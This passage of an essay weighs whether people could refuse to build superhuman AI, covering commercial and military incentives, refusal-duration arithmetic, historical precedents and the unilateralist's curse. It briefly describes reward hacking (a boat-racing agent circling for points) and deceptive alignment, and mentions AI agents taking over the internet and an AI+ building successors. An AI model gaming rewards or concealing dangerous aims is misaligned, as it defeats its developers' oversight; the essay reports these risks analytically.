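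The sums are large enough to matter to whole countries. Martin reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and that forecasters expected capital spending on AI to reach as much as 2.5 per cent of US GDP (about $800 billion) in 2027. Investors who value a company at a trillion dollars after two profitable quarters are paying mainly for systems it has not built yet.

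AI shares fell in September 2026, in the days after the heads of the leading companies called for slower development. Martin sees the market's reaction as a strong incentive against restraint, even for executives who sincerely want it. The fall suggests that investors expected a slowdown to cost money and thought the companies might mean what they said, since investors would have had little reason to sell over empty talk. But executives can choose to accept some cost. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the same weekend that safety concerns would delay his company's share listing.

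If shares instead fell because investors doubted that AI would ever repay them, developers would have less money to spend on AI+, but nobody would have refused to build it. In Chalmers's terms, the shortage of capital would be a situational obstacle, probably lasting only until investors became more hopeful.

Governments also have a stake in the spending. Martin expects any decision that hurts these companies commercially to affect the entire US economy. Amodei complained in January that data centres already accounted for a substantial part of American growth, and that this tied the government's political interests to the financial interests of large technology companies. A legislature that banned AI+ might have to explain a recession to voters, who would feel the loss of income long before they could see that the ban had prevented anything.

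### Useful systems and AI+

One reply to this view is that people want useful systems, and a useful system need not be AI+. A business that needs help with its invoices wants accuracy and a low price, and gains nothing if the system is also better at physics than any living physicist. This is correct for many uses, where intelligence beyond some level would not sell.

In some uses of AI, there is no level of capability beyond which improvement stops being useful. A drug company, a trading firm or an army gains by being better than its competitors, however good they already are. The most important case is AI research itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly able to build the next generation. A system that is good at designing AI is among the most useful tools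 a developer could have, and Chalmers's argument depends on such systems to get from AI to AI+ and then to AI++.

Competing developers could produce a superintelligence without any of them wanting one. A developer that wants only a better programming tool than its competitor's has reason enough to build a system that helps design the next one. Vinge thought that better links between people and computers could also lead to superhuman intelligence. He noted that this work was going ahead very naturally and that its developers mostly did not recognise it as a route to superhuman intelligence.

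A carefully drawn law might still separate the profitable systems from the most dangerous ones. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) outlines legislation that includes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors. This resembles Kurzweil's fine-grained relinquishment, because most products would stay on the market. But developers would lose the AI that could give them the greatest advantage over their rivals, so they would have more reason to evade such a law than nanotechnologists have to make self-copying machines.

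The reply therefore holds for most customers, who could do without AI+, but it is much weaker for the developers, who decide what to build.

### The danger to the builder

A catastrophe would also harm the people who caused it. Bales and colleagues consider the objection that causing one would be bad for business, so even a company interested only in profit would invest in safety. They find this reasonable in principle, but doubt that the company could always tell that its system was dangerous.

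Their doubt comes from the way developers train AI systems. In reinforcement learning, a developer rewards the system for good results without specifying how to get them. Developers rewarded one system for scoring points in a boat-racing game, and it steered in circles to collect points instead of trying to win. Anyone watching could see that fault, but a system might also appear safe throughout development and become dangerous only once in use, which researchers call deceptive alignment. Its makers could therefore go ahead with it even if they were very anxious to avoid a catastrophe.

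Bales and colleagues give two other reasons why people might build dangerous systems. Some people would not take the danger seriously even as the evidence mounted, just as some are unconcerned about climate change. Competition between companies and between governments would also encourage fast progress without enough attention to safety.

The objection is also weak as an argument for refusal. Fear of a catastrophe gives a company a reason to spend more on safety, which is far from a reason to give up AI+. Amodei feared in September that a swarm of AI agents with the wrong aims could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. In November he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible, but that he thought it was possible. His fear had changed how fast he wanted to build and what precautions he wanted, but he did not want to stop.

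In January 2026, Amodei called stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". But by September he was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow down. In November he still rejected stopping or pausing as infeasible and undesirable.

Predictions about what particular builders will never do deserve some caution. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* (2026), the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa gave a slowdown "zero chance", partly because he thought Elon Musk would never slow down. A few months later Musk responded favourably to Amodei's proposal, as Karpf reports, though praising an essay does not commit him to slowing down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a statement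 acknowledging that competitive pressure prevents any one company from slowing down alone.

The danger to builders weakens the commercial incentive, and could outweigh it if they became convinced that AI+ would probably kill them. At the levels of risk that most of them seem to accept, the danger has made them want precautions and want others to slow down with them.

### Law, liability and insurance

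Karpf thinks nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation rewards some uses of a technology and punishes others. On this view, commercial incentives depend partly on law, and legislators could change them.

Amodei's proposals of June 2026, modeled on aircraft regulation, show how this might work. Developers of the largest models would have to let outsiders test them for risks involving cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Developers would then have less reason to build dangerous systems, since they could not sell them. But a rule about release has a limited effect if a developer can profit by using the model privately to design its successor. To remove that incentive, the government would also have to control how companies use models they never release.

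Liability instead makes the developer pay for harm after it happens. In the example above, the developer stood to gain $100 billion and was worth $1 trillion. Suppose now that the system has a 30 per cent chance of doing $500 billion of damage. With full liability, the expected loss is $150 billion and the expected gain is only $70 billion, so a developer interested in profit should not build it.

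But liability makes no difference to the original example, with its 1 per cent chance of $50 trillion in damage. A court cannot collect more than the company has, and the calculation already assumed the company would lose everything. And no one could sue after human extinction. Ordinary liability is therefore much better at deterring accidents a company could pay for than the disasters that give people the strongest reason to refuse AI+.

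Compulsory insurance might fill this gap. An insurer covering the whole $50 trillion would have to charge at least $500 billion, the expected damage, and at that price the system would no longer be worth building. But no insurer could pay out that much, so none could honestly offer the policy. A legal requirement to buy it would in effect ban the system, and would face the same opposition as an explicit ban.

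That opposition has been strong enough to stop smaller measures. Amodei wrote in January that US policymakers had largely rejected even export controls on chips and what he considered judicious regulation, because there was so much money to be made from AI. He called this a "trap", in which the prize is so attractive that civilisation finds it hard to impose any restraint. He has since seen more willingness to act. But even a well-designed law applies only where a government enforces it, and governments have their own reasons to want AI+.

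### How the military incentive works

A government can justify building AI+, even without customers, if it believes that AI+ would make it stronger or that a rival's AI+ would make it weaker. It can pay for the work from taxes, keep it secret and exempt it from the laws that restrain companies.

Amodei expects that if AI becomes what he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", it will be the dominant source of military and economic power for any nation. A state with 100 million such geniuses could assign 10 million each to military strategy, making drones, weapons research and intelligence. He thinks a nation three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. A government that believed even part of this would be very reluctant to give up AI+ while a rival might be building it.

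The comparison is a forecast, and Amodei has a commercial interest in some of the policies he bases on it, such as keeping advanced chips from China, where some of his competitors are. But there is already evidence that a general AI system can have military value. In April 2026 Anthropic revealed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos had learned to find and exploit hidden flaws in widely used software, some of which had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. A state that finds such flaws first can use them against an enemy or repair its own systems. Axios reports that the news prompted the Trump administration to take on an unprecedented role as gatekeeper for the industry.

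US chip policy also supports this view. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and Amodei credits these controls with much of the American lead. In Chalmers's terms, the controls are a kind of active prevention, but they do not stop the United States from building AI+ itself. Amodei wants democracies to use the extra time to build powerful AI more carefully while staying ahead.

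Amodei has also recommended that democracies cooperate on AI-powered drones and on secret computing facilities for defence. He sees a legitimate case for using fully autonomous weapons against foreign enemies, though he would ban their use at home. He is among the industry's most prominent voices on the dangers of AI, yet he accepts the military argument for continuing to develop it. His example illustrates how people who greatly fear AI+ can still support building it because they fear an enemy having it even more.

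The commercial and military incentives also reinforce each other. Companies pay for research that turns out to have military uses, and a government that values those uses has a reason to protect the companies. If a government banned commercial work on AI+, its armed forces could hire the engineers.

### Weapons that states have given up

States do not want every weapon they could have. Joy cited biological weapons, which the United States gave up because they were hard to create but easy for others to copy. Aguirre cited armies of cloned soldiers. In such cases governments decided, or simply assumed, that a weapon was not worth having.

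The reasoning about biological weapons might apply to AI+. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and a spy who copied it would avoid most of the cost of creating it. Amodei wants the law to require strong protection for model weights. A government that expected its rivals to steal its AI+ within months would gain little by building it first, and might be endangered by a system it had paid for.

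But biological weapons were easier to give up. They had little use outside war, so a government could renounce them and keep the medical research. The United States could also still deter an attack with its nuclear weapons. AI+ would be useful to almost every part of a government and economy, and it is far from clear that any existing weapon would offset a rival's advantage from having it. Any military gain from an army of clones would have been slow and doubtful.

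These precedents do show that military usefulness is partly a matter of judgement, and that governments can come to see a weapon as a danger to its owner. Aguirre wants them to see AI+ this way. If they did, the military incentive would largely disappear, because armed forces have no use for a weapon they cannot control. But governments would have to believe this about AI+ in particular, while less capable systems remained useful to them.

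The signs of such a change are slight. Amodei wrote in June that the most powerful systems might come to resemble weaponisable nuclear materials more than aircraft, and that governments might then need harsher measures than he was proposing. In September the White House took steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The two governments evidently fear accidents, but a hotline would be useful to them even if both intend to keep building.

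## The view that refusal only delays, and how long past refusals lasted

Someone can believe that people may refuse to build AI+ and also that the incentives to build it are very strong. People might then hold out for years or decades before somebody built it. Chalmers leaned this way when he wrote that it is "not obvious that such prevention could be successful indefinitely", though he did not explain why in that passage. The usual reason is that people would have to keep refusing every year, and the refusal would fail the first time anyone built AI+.

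Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, takes a similar view of technology in general. According to *Technology is both constructive and destructive* (2011), his book *What Technology Wants* describes prohibitions as in effect just postponements. Applied to AI+, the argument is:

1. Once people are able to build AI+, any refusal has some chance of ending each year.
2. That chance does not fall towards zero as time passes.
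3. People can restore a lapsed ban, but they may be unable to undo the first AI+.
4. So, given enough time, AI+ will exist.

The second premise is the most doubtful. How much time is enough depends on how large the yearly chance is.

### Which part of the forecast a delay defeats

Suppose people reach AI in 2030 and governments then prevent anyone from building AI+ until 2130. A plain forecast that AI+ will come "soon after" AI would be wrong, but the forecast of AI++ within centuries could still come true.

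How long a refusal must last to defeat the longer forecast depends on when people become able to build AI+. If "within centuries" means by about 2300, an ability that arrives in 2030 would require a refusal of 270 years, while one that arrives in 2200 would require only a century. Progress since 2010 has been faster than Chalmers expected, so a refusal would have to last longer.

### The arithmetic of a refusal

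Let *h* be the chance that, in a given year, the refusal ends and somebody builds AI+. A lapse does not count if people restore the refusal before anyone builds AI+. If *h* is the same every year, the chance that the refusal lasts *T* years is (1 − *h*)^*T*.

| Yearly chance of ending | Survives 50 years | Survives 100 years | Survives 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 36% | 13% | 2% |
| 1% | 61% | 37% | 13% |
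| 0.1% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

A refusal with a 2 per cent risk of ending each year would more likely than not end within 35 years, though a government facing that risk would probably think its policy secure. For the refusal to have an even chance of lasting 200 years, the yearly risk would have to be about 0.35 per cent.

The yearly risk that a refusal ends can change over time. If it starts at 0.5 per cent and doubles every 20 years, the refusal has about an even chance of lasting 50 years but only a 1 per cent chance of lasting 100. If it starts at 2 per cent and halves every 20 years, the refusal has about a 55 per cent chance of never ending, because the later risks add up to very little. So a refusal need not eventually fail just because it has to hold every year.

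Uncertainty about *h* makes a long refusal more likely than the average value of *h* implies. Someone who thinks 2 per cent and 0.1 per cent equally likely should average the corresponding chances that a refusal lasts 200 years, 2 per cent and 82 per cent, which gives 42 per cent. Averaging the two values of *h* first, to about 1 per cent, would give only 12 per cent. A person can therefore expect most refusals to fail fairly soon and still give a very long one a substantial chance.

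### Why the risk may rise

Building superintelligence gets easier as computing gets cheaper and algorithms improve. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. He thinks some of the changes that make restraint harder are reversible. Governments could, for example, reduce the political influence of AI companies or agree to inspections they had once rejected. But he thinks it is almost impossible to reverse an algorithmic discovery or the training of a dangerous model, because nobody can prove to a rival that every copy is gone. A few years of weak enforcement could therefore raise the risk permanently.

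*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives a reason to expect a smaller rise. In its model, researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and experiments need computing power. If computing power grows half as fast, so does the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. Limits on chips would therefore slow the discovery of algorithms too. But the model excludes the possibility that AI systems rapidly improve their own software without more computing power, which would be especially dangerous to a refusal.

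If people go on making chips during a pause, developers can also catch up afterwards. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) works out the effect for a pause in which researchers learn nothing. If computing power grows exponentially at rate γ, a laboratory that stops at date *z* for a time δ forgoes this much research capacity:

*C* = e^(γ(*z*+δ)) − e^(γ*z*)

The laboratory must make up this fixed amount, but it resumes with more computing power than it had when it stopped. If computing power doubles every year and the pause lasts two years, a milestone one year away at the start of the pause arrives about 16 months late, while one five years away arrives less than two months late. On these assumptions, a short pause would hardly delay AI++ unless it also stopped the growth of computing power.

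Matthew Barnett argues in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) that the prospect of a sudden catch-up might also make people reluctant to end a pause. The longer a pause lasts, the larger the jump in capability people have to fear when it ends, so they may keep extending it.

### Why the risk may fall

Matthew Barnett estimated a 10 to 50 per cent chance that laws with no fixed expiry date would delay advanced AI for more than ten years. He observed that temporary bans can become permanent. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy, which became part of a plan to close every plant. He also thought that if a law banned AI systems until developers proved them safe, they might not manage it for decades, so the ban would continue by default.

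Officials who enforce a ban may have their own reasons to keep it. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* points out that people blame regulators for approving something harmful, but rarely for refusing something good. A ban can also keep a technology expensive. Builders of nuclear plants were cutting their costs with experience until about 1970, when regulation and public opposition began to reduce the number of new plants. With fewer plants to learn from, builders made less progress on costs, and nuclear power remained uncompetitive in many places. This effect may be weaker for AI, because developers might be able to learn what they need without selling anything.

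Matthew Barnett doubts that a pause could last more than a few decades without something like a global police state. He compares countries that broke a pause to tax havens, which persist despite repeated international efforts to stop them because each haven profits from being one. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* offers a more hopeful view of existing institutions. It argues that innovation needs educated people, capital and the rule of law, and that countries that flout international norms seldom attract innovation. Copying an existing technology is much easier. If this is right, a refusal is strongest before anyone has built the first AI+. But countries such as the United States and China already have what innovation needs, so the argument applies mainly to other countries.

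If safety research went well, people who thought a safe method was close would have more reason to wait for it, so the refusal would be less likely to break down. But if researchers found the method, people would have a good reason to lift the refusal. Whether the refusal broke down or ended because a safe method existed would matter a great deal to anyone worried about catastrophe, but it wouldn't affect Chalmers's forecast, because AI++ would exist either way.

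Many supporters of restraint want it to be temporary. Maas notes that longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, have generally thought that people should develop advanced AI eventually. Even *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes a halt that could last decades, suggests conditions for lifting it. Such plans would only delay superintelligence, even if they succeeded completely.

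People who expect to die before the refusal ends have a personal reason to end it sooner. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting if only the interests of people who already exist are considered. Each new generation could reason the same way, so a refusal would last for centuries only if many generations in a row resisted the temptation to end it.

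### Refusals in biology

History gives some evidence about how large the yearly risk might be. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain a great deal from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect them. Maas's list is broader and includes projects that governments dropped because of cost or politics. Cases are most useful for estimating *h* when people could have gone ahead and it is fairly clear whether anyone did.

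In 1974 biologists had just learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. It offered scientific fame and perhaps a way to make drugs such as insulin, although no industry yet depended on it. The biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off the experiments that seemed most dangerous. Scientists complied for about seven months, and there is no record of anyone cheating. In February 1975 scientists at a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the pause with safety rules. The organisers had always meant the pause to be temporary, and it achieved what they wanted.

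The refusal to clone human beings has lasted much longer. Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, and some people found the idea of human clones attractive. *The myth of technological inevitability* says that *Wired* regularly presented human cloning as the future between 1997 and 2002, and that Nathan Myhrvold, then Microsoft's chief technology officer, called fear of clones a form of racism. Still, few people wanted a clone enough to pay for one. Researchers avoided human cloning, and many governments banned it. No birth of a cloned human has been confirmed, although an article in The Guardian describes human cloning as having been technically possible for over a decade.

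Scientists were less successful in preventing the birth of gene-edited children. The temptation was stronger because parents might want to spare their children a disease, and from 2012 the gene-editing method CRISPR made the work much easier. Nearly all researchers held back for about six years. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls in an attempt to make them resistant to HIV. His colleagues condemned him and a Chinese court sent him to prison. The norm against creating gene-edited children survived because a few such children had little effect on anyone else. If a rogue scientist built an AI+ that could design its own successors, punishing the scientist might come too late.

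The most recent of these refusals concerns mirror life. A mirror bacterium would be made of mirror images of the molecules in ordinary organisms, and immune systems might fail to recognise it. In December 2024, 38 scientists writing in *Science* urged researchers not to create one unless compelling evidence showed that it would be safe. Some of them had themselves worked towards mirror cells. The temptation to make one is modest, because chemists can make mirror-image molecules for drugs without a living mirror cell. Two years later there is no sign that anyone has broken the refusal, but in 2024 the scientists thought the first mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, so in Chalmers's terms the capacity is still missing. The case is evidence that scientists can agree to stop before companies and careers depend on the work.

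### Weapons that only some states refused

Most governments found it fairly easy to renounce biological weapons, for the reasons that led the United States to abandon them in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. It violated the convention for almost twenty years before President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. The convention had no inspection system that might have exposed the programme.

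The American refusal appears to have lasted 57 years, but the worldwide refusal failed from the start. Other refusals that appear unbroken may also have been violated in secret, since outsiders may learn of a violation only much later. A programme to build AI+ might be harder to hide if it needed enormous data centres, but it would have to stay hidden only until it succeeded.

States had a stronger temptation to build nuclear weapons, because the weapons could protect them from invasion. Yet Maas counts 31 to 38 programmes that states undertook or considered, and says that they abandoned most of them. Sweden, for example, could probably have built a bomb, but it gave up its programme around 1970 and still has no bomb. Abstaining was easier for many states because they could rely on a nuclear-armed ally. But nine states have nuclear weapons today, including North Korea, which first tested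 one in 2006 after announcing its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. This is a good record for preventing the spread of a technology, but it fails as a model for refusing AI++ because the bomb has existed since 1945.

Maas's list also includes a 10-gigaton bomb that the physicist Edward Teller planned but no state built. It would have been about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. States developed nuclear weapons but stopped far short of Teller's bomb, much as people might develop AI and stop short of AI++. But smaller bombs could already destroy any target a general was likely to choose, so the bigger one had little extra value. Greater intelligence, by contrast, can keep its value when competitors are improving too, as the previous section explained.

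### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight, usually by releasing fine particles into the upper atmosphere. In *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study for AI Impacts, Jeffrey Heninger estimates that it would directly cost $1–10 billion a year and that the worldwide benefit would be roughly $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. He estimates that even a large country acting alone would have a net gain of about $10 billion a year.

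No country has tried to cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere in the 52 years since scientists first proposed it. Scientists rarely published on the subject until 2006, when the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen, a Nobel laureate, broke the taboo with a paper. The number of papers rose from one or two a year to more than 50 in 2009. The refusal to experiment outdoors proved stronger. Scientists planned two such experiments between 2010 and March 2023, but opposition from environmental groups and most climate scientists helped to prevent both. In 2022 a small start-up, Make Sunsets, released balloons in Mexico without asking permission. They contained far too little sulphur dioxide to affect the climate, but the Mexican government responded by announcing a ban.

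The refusal partly sustains itself. Governments will not use the method because nobody has shown that it is safe, and nobody can show this without experiments. A similar barrier might once have worked against AI, when there was little research to stop, but it would be much harder to create now that many thousands of people work in the field.

### The yearly risk the cases suggest

These cases allow a very rough estimate of *h*, counting only years in which people could have gone ahead but nobody did. The recombinant DNA pause contributes less than one year, the refusal to edit embryos about 6, human cloning about 13 if it became feasible around 2013, and geoengineering 52. Two of these refusals ended, one with the Asilomar decision and the other with He's experiment. Two endings in about 72 years put *h* at nearly 3 per cent a year. At that rate, a refusal has only about a 6 per cent chance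 of lasting a century. Including the Soviet violation would raise *h*.

But the refusals behind this average differ widely, since two ended within six years and the other two remain unbroken. If some refusals are inherently more durable than others, the chance of one lasting a century is higher than the average rate implies, as in the earlier example with 2 per cent and 0.1 per cent.

Even the refusals that have lasted are weak evidence about whether refusal can last for centuries. Cloning and geoengineering together provide 65 years without a failure. With a 4.5 per cent risk of failure each year, a run that long would still happen about one time in twenty, so it does not rule out even that high a risk with much confidence. Ruling out a yearly risk above 0.1 per cent with the same confidence would take about 3,000 years of unbroken refusal, and modern technologies have not existed long enough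 to provide that.

Maas mentions two much older refusals. The Tokugawa shogunate in Japan restricted firearms for about 250 years, although historians disagree about whether it banned them. In England, people went centuries without building mechanised sawmills because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Both refusals lasted long enough to matter for Chalmers's forecast, but neither was worldwide. The Dutch had sawmills in the meantime, and Japan's long isolation from foreign weapons ended after American warships arrived in 1853. If only one country refused to build AI+, it could expect similar pressure from abroad.

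### How far the comparison with AI holds

The most common objection to such precedents is that the refused technologies were less profitable than AI, but they were not obviously less beneficial to society. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* values faster testing of covid vaccines at $1–10 trillion. Drug companies might have saved more than a month by deliberately infecting vaccinated volunteers, but they completed no such trial until regulators had approved several vaccines.

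But most of that benefit would have gone to the public. It is far from clear that Pfizer or Moderna would have earned much more by finishing a month or two earlier. AI Impacts considers this the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation, and expects the value of AI to be easier to capture than the value of nuclear power or geoengineering. The objection is therefore sound if it is about the profits of those who would build the technology. AI companies already earn large revenues, and no company was earning comparable sums from any of the technologies above when people refused it.

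Partial success also reduces the danger less with AI. Someone worried about nuclear waste will think two power stations are about twice as bad as one, so a policy that prevents most of them removes most of the danger. But a single AI+ system might endanger everyone, so preventing most such systems might leave much of the danger in place.

Other differences could make people more likely to refuse AI+. The AI Impacts project deliberately looks for cases in which the harm would not directly affect the person deciding. The builders of AI+ would be risking their own lives, so they would have a selfish reason to stop that most people in these cases lacked. People have also refused technologies that were arguably safer than the alternatives. Heninger, for example, thinks the risks of geoengineering are much smaller than those of unchecked climate change. If people can give up something so useful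 over a modest danger, they might do the same over a much larger one. But people's fears do not closely match the actual danger. Opponents of nuclear power still cite Fukushima, and AI+ may give no comparable warning before it is too late to refuse it.

### Whether the cases are a fair sample

AI Impacts finds its cases by brainstorming, asking people and searching earlier writing, then chooses the promising ones. This is a reasonable way to learn how refusals work, but not how common they are. Famous and clear-cut refusals are the easiest to think of, and the method does not count all the tempting technologies that people developed. A rate estimated from the list will probably make restraint look more successful than it is.

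Kelly's examples have the opposite bias. In The Technium's *The Futility of Prohibition*, he lists inventions that societies once widely banned, including crossbows, large sailing ships, blood transfusions, vaccines and computers. All of them are familiar because people eventually built or used them anyway. A successfully suppressed invention would be much less likely to come to mind. Maas's point about forgotten weapons projects applies here too.

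We also don't know how long the refusals that still hold will last. Electric cars had as large a share of the American market as petrol cars in the 1900s, but then almost disappeared, and people seemed to have given them up. Maas attributes this partly to the more masculine image of petrol cars, though poor batteries surely mattered too. Electric cars returned about a century later, after batteries improved.

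Two examples on Maas's list are setbacks to AI itself. Early work on neural networks, the method behind today's leading systems, may have lost decades because money and attention went to other approaches. In the early 1990s the American defence research agency DARPA ended a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing. In the mid-1990s both could have passed for abandoned technologies, although neither was a refusal made out of fear.

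## Whether one willing developer is enough

The refusals to clone human beings and to cool the planet have held even though a single laboratory or government could have ended them. Many people doubt that a refusal to build AI+ could hold as these have. They reason that if enough independent developers are able to build it, at least one will always be willing, and one willing developer is enough to end the refusal.

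### The arithmetic of many actors

Suppose there are *n* capable actors, and each has a probability *a* of abstaining throughout the period. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them abstain is *a*^*n*. If *a* is 90 per cent, it is 59 per cent for five actors, 35 per cent for ten and 12 per cent for twenty. A group can therefore be very likely to produce AI+ even if each actor in it is very reluctant.

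Governments could make the decisions less independent, because a law or treaty changes many of them at once. Let *c* be the probability that an effective rule binds every capable actor, and suppose that without one they decide independently as before. Then

P(nobody builds AI+) = *c* + (1 − *c*)*a*^*n*

| Capable actors | All abstain, no law (*a* = 90%) | All abstain, 30% chance of a binding law | Value of *a* needed for an even chance without a law |
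|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 71% | 87% |
| 10 | 35% | 54% | 93% |
| 20 | 12% | 39% | 97% |
| 100 | below 0.01% | 30% | 99.3% |

As the number of actors grows, voluntary restraint contributes less, until the chance that they all refuse equals the chance of a binding law. The figures for twenty and a hundred actors are probably too high, since governments would find it harder to negotiate with and inspect so many parties.

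Actors can also make the same choice without a law if they respond to the same evidence. Suppose there is an even chance that research will show AI+ to be very dangerous. If it does, each actor abstains with probability 99 per cent, and otherwise with probability 81 per cent. Each actor's overall probability of abstaining is still 90 per cent, but the chance that all ten abstain is 51 per cent, compared with 35 per cent if they chose independently. With twenty actors, it is 42 per cent instead of 12.

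"Someone will always be willing" is a safe prediction only if there are many capable actors and they decide separately. It would have been a poor prediction about geoengineering. If twenty states had been capable of geoengineering and had decided independently, each would have needed to be about 97 per cent likely to abstain for there to be an even chance that none went ahead. Either states were extremely reluctant or, more plausibly, they shared the same doubts and listened to the same scientists.

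The formula leaves out how rivals react to one another, which the next section covers. It also treats *a* as a given, although the organisations able to build AI+ are mostly those that set out to build it. Having only a few capable developers does little to prevent AI+ if they are the ones most willing to build it. If there were five, each 50 per cent likely to abstain, the chance that all five would abstain is about 3 per cent.

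### The unilateralist's curse

One actor might go ahead when others refuse, out of good intentions as well as greed or recklessness. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider groups in which everyone wants what is best for the world and any member can act alone. Members make different errors in judging whether the act is good, and the member with the most favourable estimate decides for everyone. The group therefore acts more often than it should.

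If five developers honestly try to work out whether AI+ would benefit the world, one may build it even though the other four are opposed. Their scores might be −3, −2, −1.5, −0.5 and +0.5, where anything above zero means that someone should build it. The average is −1.3, but the fifth developer builds it because their own score is positive.

The unilateralist's curse is named after the "winner's curse" in auctions. Armstrong (2016) points out in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winner of an auction may well have paid too much, because everyone else thought the item was worth less. Similarly, a developer who finds that nobody else is willing to build AI+ has some evidence that they overestimated its value.

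In the mathematical model, each actor's estimate is the true value of the act plus a random error. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the true value is −1, each actor has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly thinking the act worthwhile. With four actors, there is about an even chance that at least one goes ahead, and with ten the chance is 82 per cent. The arithmetic is the same as before, with *a* equal to 84 per cent, but the model explains why a careful and public-spirited person might fail to abstain: they overestimate the value of the act.

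The curse weakens quickly if the act is clearly bad. At a true value of −2, the chance that at least one of ten actors goes ahead falls to 21 per cent, and at −3 it is about 1 per cent. The chance depends on how bad the act is compared with the size of people's errors in judging it. For AI+ those errors are probably large, because well-informed people disagree about whether it would cure most diseases or kill everyone. If the danger is real, research that narrowed this disagreement could help a refusal hold as much as reducing the number of developers would.

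Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same. Austin thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024), a study of the psychology of such decisions, gives a more recent example. One team synthesised the horsepox virus and published its genome, so the information became available even though other scientists might have withheld it for fear of helping someone make a weapon.

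### The principle of conformity

To counter the curse, Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity". Anyone who acts for the common good and could act alone should become less likely to act alone, by enough to cancel the group's bias. They suggest three ways to comply.

The actors can share their evidence and arguments before deciding. If that is impractical or they still disagree, each can estimate the act's value on the assumption that everyone else has judged it harmful. In one version of the model, an actor who would otherwise proceed at any estimate above zero should proceed only above 0.54 if there are two actors, and only above 1 if there are four. The actors can also keep their own opinions but leave the decision to a law, an institution or a majority vote. If they can't hold a vote, they can try to predict its result.

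A vote requires deciding who should take part. People who judged a technology harmful may never have acquired the ability to build it, so a vote among those who can build it would favour the enthusiasts. This applies strongly to AI, since someone who expected AI+ to be a disaster would have been unlikely to found a company to develop it. Bostrom and colleagues also ask whether to exclude an actor who intends to go ahead whatever the result. Exclusion might be fair, but the other actors would still need a way to stop that actor.

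The curse can also prevent useful agreements. When an agreement needs everyone's consent, the member who thinks worst of it can block it, as when one permanent member of the UN Security Council vetoes a resolution. If a treaty against AI+ required every capable state to ratify it, one state that overestimated the treaty's drawbacks could keep it from taking effect. A single developer that overestimated the benefits of AI+ could then build it.

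*The Unilateralist's Curse* itself raises a historical objection to the principle. Much of what people now regard as progress began with dissidents whose contemporaries disapproved. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among the officials with access to them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* treats this as a serious concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful dissidents may be better remembered than harmful ones, and that people in earlier centuries were perhaps too deferential for other reasons, so the curse pushed them towards the right amount of independence. The reply is plausible but hard to test. A better answer for AI+ is that humanity survived every mistake in the historical record, so good average results from past dissent give little reassurance about a case where one mistake could be fatal.

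The principle binds only people who are trying to do good. A company that wants profits or a government that wants power may agree that AI+ is bad for the world and build it anyway. For them, only an enforced rule will work.

### A single AI+

Chalmers applied similar reasoning to the machines themselves. He thought a single AI+ eager to create greater AI+ might well be enough to lead to AI++ if it were the first AI+ to exist. If others came before it, they might control it and prevent this.

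One willing developer is enough only if nobody can stop it. Goertzel's AI Nanny was meant to be able to stop such a developer, but Chalmers warned that if a single project broke away before the nanny was ready, the result might be worse than if nobody had tried to build one.

Many AI+ systems need not be many independent actors. A million copies of one system would share the same training and probably much the same motives. If its developers had made it unwilling to create successors, the copies would probably be unwilling too, but if the developers had failed, all the copies might be willing.

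Chalmers called it "probably inevitable" that someone would produce an unconfined AI+ when explaining why it would be better for the first one to be benign. He presumably expected someone to produce one because progress gives more people the ability to do so. Whether he was right therefore depends on how many developers there are and how fast their number is growing, and there is now good evidence on both.

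### How many developers there are

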